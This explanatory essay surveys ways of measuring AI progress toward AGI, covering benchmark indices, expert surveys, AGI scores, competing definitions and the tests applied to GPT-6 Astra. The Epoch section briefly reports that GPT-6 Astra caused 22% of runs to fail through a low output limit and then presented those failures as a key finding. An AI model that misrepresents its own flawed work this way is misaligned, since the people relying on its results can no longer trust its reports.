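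The OECD released the indicators in June 2025 as a beta version and acknowledged limitations raised in peer review. The ratings reflect AI as of November 2024, when the OECD finalised them, so they do not cover the models of late 2026. The technical report responds to early feedback from computer scientists and policymakers. It also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, counts this scale as a tenth indicator. The experts who built the scales thus had to decide which abilities to include, as well as how well AI performs on them.

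### Two models with nearly the same index score

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for the top score, with about 174 points. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2.

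In an earlier round in October, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score of 65% means that a model's work met 65% of the items on the list Epoch would use to assess an employee. Only a score of 100% means Epoch could hand over the task. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

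In that October round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. If the tasks and the grading stayed the same, Anthropic's new model gained 17 points on this work and OpenAI's gained nothing, although both companies' index scores went up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) offers a possible reason in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This weakness would often show up when a colleague makes a request but hardly at all in a benchmark with precise instructions.

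It would be a mistake to conclude that Fable 5.2 is simply better at real work and that the index missed it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports other work tests on which Astra comes first, and so does the humanoid robot test:

| Test | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Roughly tied |
| Epoch's own tasks | Research, writing, graphics and data analysis | Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points |
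| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in several steps | Astra ahead by 5.5 points |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal assignments | Astra's pass rate more than twice as high |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Control of a simulated humanoid robot | Astra ahead by 13.5 points |

OpenAI chose which results to publish, and Mowshowitz points out that such charts are always somewhat selective. Epoch's evidence is also limited, with only 11 tasks in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round also had 11 equally weighted tasks, the whole gap could come from two tasks that Fable 5.2 did perfectly and Astra failed completely. Still, it would be hard to explain all five rows with one ranking. The two models have different strengths, and the index score summarizes each fairly only for someone whose needs resemble the index's mix of benchmarks.

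Splitting the index by field can change which model ranks higher. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the September version of Astra 166 points overall and Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering, Astra has 164 and Fable 5.1 has 167, so a programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for the job.

### The case for a single scale

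Detailed profiles take more work to produce, especially in surveys. If a survey asked experts to forecast AI's level on each of the OECD's nine ability scales for three future years, a full answer would take 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 probabilities, because each scale has four levels above the first. Few busy researchers would fill in such a form carefully. Even in the 2022 survey, far fewer experts answered the harder questions about impact than the questions about likelihood. A single scale needs only one answer per year, and the result is easy to understand.

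Abilities are also correlated. In October, the two models that led on Epoch's own tasks were also near the top of its index, within a few points of each other. If systems that do well on one kind of task usually do well on others, one number can capture much of the difference between a weak system and a strong one. That number is least informative when two systems are close, as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are.

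A single number is also convenient for tracking progress, provided that its meaning stays fixed. Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's breakdown of the index but 166 in Mantell and Stewart's newsletter of 23 October, so a reader who compared scores from different dates could mistake a revision for progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's work tasks because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try. Removing tasks that AI has mastered lowers the average score, so a series of such averages would understate progress. Percentage scores for AGI, too, are comparable over time only if their meaning stays fixed.

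One way to keep a single scale is to fix how general a capability is being rated before anyone rates it. *RAIL* (2026) presents a program that reads a description of an AI technology and assigns the technology one readiness level from 1 to 9. The program builds on the Joint Research Centre's charts, but it first determines how broad a capability the description covers, then rates readiness for that scope alone. When two neighbouring levels both seem to fit, it picks the lower one. The organisers of an expert survey could similarly name a list of tasks and ask how well AI performs on them. This would give them one number per year that they could compare across years, and readers would know that it did not cover a wider range of tasks.

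## Asking how much of the distance to AGI has been covered

Some organisers ask experts what fraction of the distance to human-level AI the field has already covered. The answer places AI on a scale from 0 to 100%, and anyone who assumes a rate of progress can use it to estimate when AI will reach human level.

### Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson began collecting such estimates in 2012 at a conference on uncertainty in AI, a field he had worked in until 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that research on probability had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in the previous twenty years. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked other experts, mostly at talks and workshops, how far their own subfield had come in twenty years compared with how far it had to go.

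AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists 15 estimates, counting the group at the conference as one. Twelve of them are 10% or less, and eight of those are 5% or less.

To get a date from a fraction, suppose that a subfield covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years at constant speed. It moved *f*/*T* per year and has 1 − *f* left to cover, so the remaining time in years is:

*T*(1 − *f*)/*f*

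With *T* = 20, an answer of 5% gives 20 × 0.95/0.05 = 380 years, and an answer of 10% gives 20 × 0.90/0.10 = 180 years. An expert who hesitates between 5% and 10% is therefore hesitating between dates two centuries apart. Here is what the formula makes of some of the answers:

| Subfield | Expert and year | Covered in 20 years | Years left at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
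| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Less than 0.5% | More than 3,980 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the formula to all of Hanson's data and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392, which is what a 5% answer from 2012 implies. Hanson concluded only that there was probably "at least a century to go" at current rates.

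The weak point of this extrapolation is its assumption of constant speed. AI Impacts records nine respondents' views on speed. Four saw acceleration, three saw none and two thought progress was slowing. If the 5% answer is right, a subfield has been covering 1.25 percentage points every five years. If its speed now doubles at the start of each five-year period, it covers 2.5 points in the first period, then 5, 10, 20 and 40, for a total of 77.5 points after 25 years. Together with the initial 5%, that leaves 17.5 points. The subfield would cover 80 points in a full sixth period, so it reaches human level after about 26 years instead of 380.

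| Speed from now on | Years left if *f* = 5% | Years left if *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 | 180 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 66 | 48 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 43 | 33 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 26 | 21 |

In the bottom row, the two answers are only five years apart, so the date depends much more on the doubling time than on the fraction. Hanson asked whether progress had sped up, but not by how much.

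### The same question in ESPAI

AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a more formal version of the question in 2016, in the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and considered three points: where the area was when they started, where it was now, and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied there. They then estimated what fraction of the distance from the first point to the third the area had covered.

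AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers and left out areas that had already reached human level. The median implied wait was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's data. Experience made a large difference:

| Time in the area | Respondents | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years (also counted in the row above) | 8 | 142 |

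Hanson questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field, which may explain part of the gap between the two surveys, but eight people are too few to show how much.

Researchers with different amounts of experience can get different dates even if they agree on every fact. Suppose an area is 100 steps long and moved one step a year for 15 years, then four steps a year for five, reaching step 35. A researcher who was there from the start has seen 35 steps in 20 years, so the formula gives 37 more years. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen 20 of the 85 steps that remained, and the formula gives 16 more years because the colleague's average includes only the fast years. This may have happened in the survey, since 67% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. AI Impacts also considers the explanation that newer researchers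 overrate the progress they have seen.

When the survey asked for a date directly, the median answer was 40 years from 2016, which is also 2056. Subgroups' answers ranged from 24 to 142 years, so the match looks more like luck than confirmation. Estimates have since moved earlier. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest ESPAI round, published in September 2026, puts the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence at 2042.

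The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the distance question, but the published summary has no result for it. The summary does cover another set of questions about the past, on how much less AI would have progressed if researchers had had less to work with. AI Impacts gives these medians:

| Imagined change | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort over the past decade | 25% |
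| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Computing hardware 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 60% |

These answers make it hard to believe that progress will continue at a constant speed for several centuries. If past progress relied on hardware getting cheaper, continuing at the same speed requires it to keep getting cheaper. Even if the cost of computing fell only tenfold each decade, after 380 years a dollar would buy 10³⁸ times as much. Someone who accepts Hanson's extrapolation has to think either that human-level AI needs an increase on that scale, or that progress depends mainly on something else, such as ideas that come slowly however much computing researchers have.

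### What the percentage measures

The same progress in AI can be a small or a large part of the distance to AGI, depending on the unit used to measure it. "Halfway there" has a clear meaning on a trip from London to Edinburgh because that distance is measured in miles.

A hypothetical program can initially handle tasks that take a person one minute. Its developers want it to handle tasks of 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, and the length it can handle doubles every year. After five years it handles tasks of 32 minutes. Measured in minutes, it has covered 31 of 1,023, or 3% of the distance, and the formula predicts another 160 years. Measured in doublings, it has covered five of ten, or 50%, and the formula predicts another five years. The second prediction is correct because the program gains one doubling every year, which is a constant rate.

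Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the unit. The program's progress accelerates when measured in minutes but is steady when measured in doublings, so two experts who watched it could agree on what it did and still disagree about whether its progress was accelerating.

Neither Hanson nor AI Impacts gave respondents a unit. The 2022 questionnaire calls "progress in AI capabilities" imprecise and asks for progress "as you naturally conceive of it", at least in its questions about inputs. Respondents in 2016 may have conceived of progress differently from one another. Those who named machine learning as a whole as their area had a median of 32 years left, while those who named a narrower area, such as robotics, had 44. The first figure should be the larger one, because machine learning as a whole should not reach human level before its parts do.

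The end point can also move. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, each challenge that AI overcomes expands people's idea of what human-level AI involves. If AI goes from 40 to 50 units while the end point moves from 100 to 125, it is still 40% of the way there. Hanson tried to prevent this by asking about each field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier. He also worried about the opposite bias, since with hindsight anyone can define a field around whatever has gone well.

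### Counting tasks

One way to measure the distance to AGI is to estimate the share of human tasks that AI can do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people do for pay, and asked what percentage AI systems could feasibly complete. The median answer was 21.5% for 2018, 40% for five years later and 60% for ten years later.

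They also asked when AI would be able to do a given share of these tasks at least as well as a typical human. For some questions, all AI systems counted together, so a large collection of narrow programs would be enough. Others required a "broadly capable" system, meaning a single algorithm that can do a wide variety of tasks. These are the median numbers of years from 2018 until respondents saw a 50% chance:

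| Share of human tasks | All systems together | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

The distinction adds seven and a half years at 90% of tasks and nothing at 99%. Perhaps respondents thought narrow programs could not cover the last few per cent. They may also have used "fifty years" as a round number meaning "a long time".

Respondents expected progress, measured in tasks, to slow toward the end. Going from 21.5% to 60% in ten years is almost 4 percentage points a year, and at that rate AI would be able to do every task by about 2039, but the median date for 99% was 2068. The acceleration in ESPAI would instead make progress at the end fast.

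A task is a better unit than "distance", but still a loose one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave respondents no list of tasks, so one respondent could count drafting a contract as a single task and another could count it as twenty. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, even for 2018, when respondents were judging AI that already existed. The researchers concluded that these percentages had minimal value for quantitative forecasting. The results are also slightly inconsistent. Respondents' median estimate was that AI could do 60% of tasks in ten years, but they gave only an even chance that it could do 50% by then.

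### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, replaced the expert's overall impression with a set of tests. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their AGI score has ten components worth 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. The components come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without drawing on that kind of research.

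| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, others' beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
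| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reactions and simple operations | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These results allow a rough check on the estimate Cardie gave Hanson. Her 20% for language processing implies that AI would reach human level in 2093, but GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing only twelve years after she gave it. The tests do not cover her whole field, but they make another seven decades look implausible. Dollar's estimate for robotic grasping has held up better, since language models still handled objects badly in the humanoid robot test of November 2026.

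A date for AGI extrapolated from the total score is also unreliable, because progress was uneven across the components. GPT-5 came out almost two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that speed, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, and AGI would arrive around the start of 2029. But 10 of the 30 points came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has the maximum score. Of the 43 points left, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4, so the total would never reach 100% if those three components continued at the same rate.

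The score is measured in points, and someone had to decide how many each ability is worth. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth 1 point, and common sense is worth 2. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to giving equal weight to broad abilities such as speed and long-term memory storage. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points, though Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 52%.

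Changing how the components are combined affects the result much more. In an ordinary average, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages over a range of formulas, some of which let the weakest components dominate, and gives GPT-5 about 24%. Whether this method is fairer than an ordinary average depends on how far abilities can substitute for one another. For example, a person who forgets each day's events can still translate a letter but could hardly run a project for a month.

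Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They weight the components equally to favour breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable and warn that the total could mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage, and so would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Grading also requires judgement. The framework specifies tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so people who grade the same system by hand can reach different totals. They are likely to disagree about memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and searches of stored documents as workarounds that hide a missing ability, whereas a more lenient grader might give points to any product that retains information about its user.

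In August 2026, the score's official website still showed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore the score of a model from 2025, and it would be wrong to quote it for OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

### Brockman's 70–80%

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave a higher percentage in a podcast interview published on 1 April 2026. Kantrowitz (2026), in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, asked him whether he agreed with the head of Nvidia that AGI had already arrived. Brockman replied that people define AGI differently and that where to draw the line was more of a "vibe" than science. When Kantrowitz concluded that OpenAI was not there yet, Brockman answered, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there."

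R&D World took this to mean that AI had come 70–80% of the way to AGI, which is the natural reading, since Brockman went on to say "we're quite close". But he said "I'm" and was answering a question about whether he agreed, so he may have meant that he was 70–80% of the way to calling present systems AGI, which would describe his confidence in the label rather than AI's progress.

On either reading, the percentage has no unit. Brockman said he was using a personal definition, and he did not list any abilities or weights. Elsewhere in the interview with Kantrowitz, he said that new models around December 2025 went from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. Those percentages are easier to interpret because they count tasks, though he did not specify whose.

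Brockman's 70–80% and GPT-5's 57% measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that AI gained 13 to 23 points in eight months. Brockman expects AGI to handle almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer, while Hendrycks and colleagues also give points for keeping a beat and reacting quickly. If a model improved greatly at office work but not at rhythm, Brockman's percentage would rise much more than the AGI score.

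## Defining the top of the scale

Brockman could call himself 70–80% of the way to AGI without defining it, but survey organisers have to give a definition, or each respondent will supply their own. They must decide which people AI has to match, at which tasks and at what cost. Organisers who decide differently will be asking about different machines, even though they call them all AGI.

### The choices in a definition

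Müller and Bostrom set the threshold at a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used AI Impacts' stricter threshold in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. This threshold, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

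*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The survey defined AGI as "AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human scientists", whether or not they have other advanced abilities.

The most detailed definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

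The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained on.

| Choice | Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | Field | LEAP | Cybernews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
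| Human standard | Typical human | Human workers | Best scientists | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Well-trained person |
| Tasks | Most professions | Every task | STEM research | At least 90% of tasks in every desk occupation | A wide range |
| Physical work | Counts | Counts | Unclear for laboratory work | Does not count | Does not count |
| Cost | Any | Below human cost | Any | Up to 5 times human cost | Any |
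| New tasks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
| One system or many | One | Many allowed | Many allowed | One | One |
| Availability | Must exist | Must be feasible | Must exist | Must be on sale | Must exist |

Müller and Bostrom compare AI with a typical human, though for a job like surgery they presumably meant a typical surgeon. A typical human has never performed surgery, so a machine could match one and still be dangerously bad at it. Field avoids this problem by comparing AI with the best scientists, a definition chosen because it was concrete but broad enough to cover various ideas of superhuman AI. This sets a much higher standard, which changes the meaning of the survey's results. Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but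 both statements refer to AI that outdoes the best scientists. Someone could doubt that current methods will produce such AI and still expect them to automate most office work within a few years.

Even a modest human standard becomes superhuman when it applies to many occupations at once. Nobody is a competent accountant, translator, structural engineer and tax lawyer, let alone in the top tenth of all four professions. This may be one reason why, as Agüera y Arcas told Musser, many people now say "AGI" when they mean what he would call superintelligence.

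The share of tasks a system has mastered can be counted across all occupations or within each one, and LEAP's definition counts within each. In a hypothetical economy with 100 desk occupations, each made up of ten equally important tasks, a system that does every task in 99 occupations but only eight of the ten in the last has mastered 99.8% of all tasks. It fails LEAP's definition because it falls below 90% in one occupation. A system that does nine of the ten tasks in every occupation passes, though it has mastered only 90% of all tasks. A footnote in the same Forecasting Research Institute article instead sets the threshold at outperforming the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. If the first system did its tasks better than anyone alive, it would meet the footnote's threshold but still fail the main definition.

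A price change can move an AI system across the threshold even if its abilities stay the same. Suppose a professional costs $60 an hour and an AI system costs $400 for the same work. The system fails both the HLMI test, which requires a cost below $60, and LEAP's, which allows $300. If the developer then halves the price to $200, the system meets LEAP's cost limit. Organisers who care about effects on jobs have good reason to include cost, but those who want to know about intelligence should probably leave it out.

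The older definitions neglect learning, which can mean working out the rules of a game within one session, remembering them the next week, or needing as few examples as a person does. Joscha Bach, whom Musser calls an AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet and should learn better than people do from far less reading. A system could do every office job in the country and still not qualify as AGI by that standard.

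### Which definition is strictest?

One definition is stricter than another if every system that meets the first also meets the second, but not the other way round. The four invented systems below show how seldom this holds:

| System | Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | Field | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher:** beats the best scientists at all STEM research and can do nothing else | No | No | Yes | No |
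| **Office worker:** on sale at a normal wage, beats 95% of professionals at every desk task but never the best ones | Depends on "most" | No | No | Yes |
| **Robot:** a prototype that does 80% of all professions as well as their typical members, at ten times the wage | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Collection:** laboratory machines, each built for one task, that together do every task better and more cheaply than the best people | No | Yes | Yes | No |

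Field's definition has the highest human standard, but the researcher meets it and fails the other three definitions. The collection meets HLMI, which looks strictest because it covers every task, but fails Müller and Bostrom's definition, which requires one machine that can do many jobs. The collection also fails LEAP's test because nobody can buy it. At most one pair of definitions in the table can be ranked by strictness, since HLMI is stricter than Field's definition if "human workers" includes the best scientists.

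These systems are extreme cases. Real abilities tend to improve together, so a world with HLMI would probably soon have a product that also met LEAP's definition. But analysts cannot assume that a survey with a later date used a stricter threshold than one with an earlier date. Calling a threshold "stricter" is meaningful only if the analyst specifies which choice in the definition is stricter.

### GPT-6 Astra and four tests

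In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman said that he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test. The AGI Society, a research association, then compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Four of the tests in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) show how different the evidence can be:

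| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions | Tested: 62.7% in one set-up, 99.9% in another |
| Imitation Game | Converse like a person | Only results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot explain from its design | Only results from earlier GPT models |
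| Marcus–Brundage test | Complete at least eight of ten very different tasks | Marcus's estimate: one or two |

Astra therefore met the first test in one set-up, and nobody had run the next two on Astra itself. If Gary Marcus is right, it fell well short of the last, a set of ten tasks he wrote with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of AI companies. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports his estimate, which is an opinion he gave in an article disputing Huang's claim, not the result of a trial.

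The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* Its review separated direct tests from estimates, earlier systems' results and abilities for which it found no comparable test. The separation matters because Astra may have abilities that no one has tested, and because its supporters cannot credit it with what other models have done. Within days of the announcement, for instance, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check it. Both steps would count under a definition of AGI that allows several systems to be considered together, but if the definition requires a single system, Astra would get credit only for formalising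 and checking the proof.

ARC-AGI-3 produced the clearest result, but even that depends on the set-up. Its games are abstract, turn-based environments, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of connecting the model to the games. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The other set-up, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

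With the standard set-up, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers selected. With the adapter, it never scored below 96.7%. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The people came from a sample of about 500 members of the general public, and each level's median includes only those who completed it.

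ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, which Astra did not. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer, and that Nvidia built software around Claude Opus 5 that took the model from 30.2% to clearing every level. I think 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models and 99.9% for judging what a customer can do with the product. A threshold definition that refers to an "AI system" should specify whether the system includes the surrounding software.

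Even a score of 100% in both set-ups would not have shown that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they test only a small part of that ability. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. In effect, it treats passing the test as necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

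OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Neither benchmark has a pass mark for AGI, so anyone who wants to use the 41.4% as evidence that Astra is or isn't AGI has to set one themselves.

The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite verdict from the AGI Society on the same model. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) says that Astra meets a definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. As Diario TI explains, Forrester's analysts looked for learning, collaboration and tool building. They accepted learning that lasts only one session and collaboration that is still unreliable. Many people who reject the AGI label would agree with that description of Astra but say it describes something less than AGI.

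### Can anyone measure AGI?

Some researchers think that better definitions will not solve the problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* that the term makes it harder for the field to choose good goals. Two of the six traps they describe are the illusion of consensus, in which people seem to share a goal because they use the same word, and the presumption that the goal is neutral, when choosing it involves political and ethical judgements. The paper is about research planning, but both traps also apply to surveys. A median date for "AGI" looks like an agreed forecast even if half of the respondents were thinking of AI that can do office work and the other half of AI as capable as Einstein.

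The survey definitions reflect value judgments. LEAP's definition covers only "economically useful" tasks, which leaves out raising one's own children. Its restriction to non-physical work also leaves out most of what plumbers and nurses do. Field's definition makes scientific research the mark of general intelligence. No experiment could show that one of these choices is correct, because they concern which human abilities matter. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that notions of intelligence also vary across places and over time.

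Tests can also mislead. The same article describes Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unspoken cues. The opposite error is to underrate someone who does badly only because the procedure is unfamiliar. Astra's 62.7% could understate its ability in this way if the standard set-up mostly penalises it for losing its own reasoning. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI and that the "G" probably means "there will never be a single test".

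The usual reply is to fix an operational definition, one that specifies what to check and what result counts. Such a definition can include a value judgement. Reasonable people dispute what income counts as poverty, but once a government sets the line, anyone can count the households below it. LEAP's definition is close to operational. Checking it fully would take an enormous study of every desk occupation, but people who disagreed about whether AI had met it would know what to check.

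An operational definition can still measure the wrong thing. *A Definition of AGI*, the framework that gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, bars external tools from its memory tests. *A bad definition of AGI* asks whether the framework claims that some AGIs would score 100% or that all of them would. The first claim is modest, but the second is false if a machine can be general while relying on a searchable archive instead of built-in memory, as many people rely on a diary. A survey that adopted the framework could therefore get a late date for AGI from experts who expected such a machine within a few years.

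*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs any experience and does not reveal it in advance to the AI or to the person taking the same test. Developers cannot prepare a system for tasks they have not seen, so the test checks generality better than a fixed set of tasks would. However, it is a worse threshold for a survey, because respondents would have to forecast the judge's choices as well as AI's progress.

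Organisers can also ask about specific abilities instead of using the word "AGI". Grace and colleagues asked about both HLMI and specific milestones, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch. Unlike a single question about human-level AI, such questions can show which abilities experts expect first and how many years apart they expect them. In an early example that Müller and Bostrom summarise, 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel prize by 2045.

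Forecasts about named abilities are also easier to check, because people don't have to agree on what intelligence means. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

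I find this the stronger reply, but policymakers want to know when AI will be able to do most of what people do, and they cannot learn that from a forecast about software tasks. If organisers publish only a list of abilities, readers will decide for themselves how many of them add up to AGI, and the vagueness will return. Asking about several named abilities and one carefully defined threshold in the same survey would at least let readers see how the two relate.

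### When the standard moves

People often complain that critics raise the standard for AGI whenever AI reaches it. Musser agrees that the field used to do this, after programs beat people at chess and Go and again after chatbots appeared. Forrester says the industry has been extending the definition for years, and presents itself as refusing to do so in its own verdict.

Some of these changes were justified. Before computers played chess well, it was reasonable to guess that grandmaster play required general intelligence. Then programs that could do nothing else reached that level. Dropping chess as a test corrected the mistaken guess without changing the meaning of "general". The complaint has more force when someone adds a requirement only after seeing a system meet the old ones. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark, but without a test for that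 spark, nobody could show that a future model has it.

ARC Prize replaces its benchmarks as AI improves, but this does not necessarily mean it is changing its criteria for AGI. Before Astra achieved a perfect score, ARC Prize had said that such a score would not prove AGI, and its stated definition is broader than any of its benchmarks. Publishing criteria in advance does not ensure agreement. Forrester and Marcus both judged Astra by criteria they had written before its release, and Forrester concluded that it was AGI while Marcus found that it could do only one or two of his ten tasks.

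The standard can move down as well. Musser observes that the leading AI companies, which once had good reason to describe AGI as a distant goal, now try to erase the distinction between human and machine. A definition limited to work on a computer, like the one Ethan Mollick used to judge Claude Fable 5.2, is easier to meet than one that also covers physical work and dealing with people. Mollick acknowledges in One Useful Thing that this limit excludes most jobs.

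Human performance also changes over time. Suppose an AI system outperforms 90% of accountants in 2025. By 2028, accountants who use the system may do better work than it does alone, so the system could fall below the 90th percentile without getting any worse. LEAP prevents this by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025. The other four definitions don't specify a year, so respondents have to guess whether the humans in the comparison are allowed to use AI.

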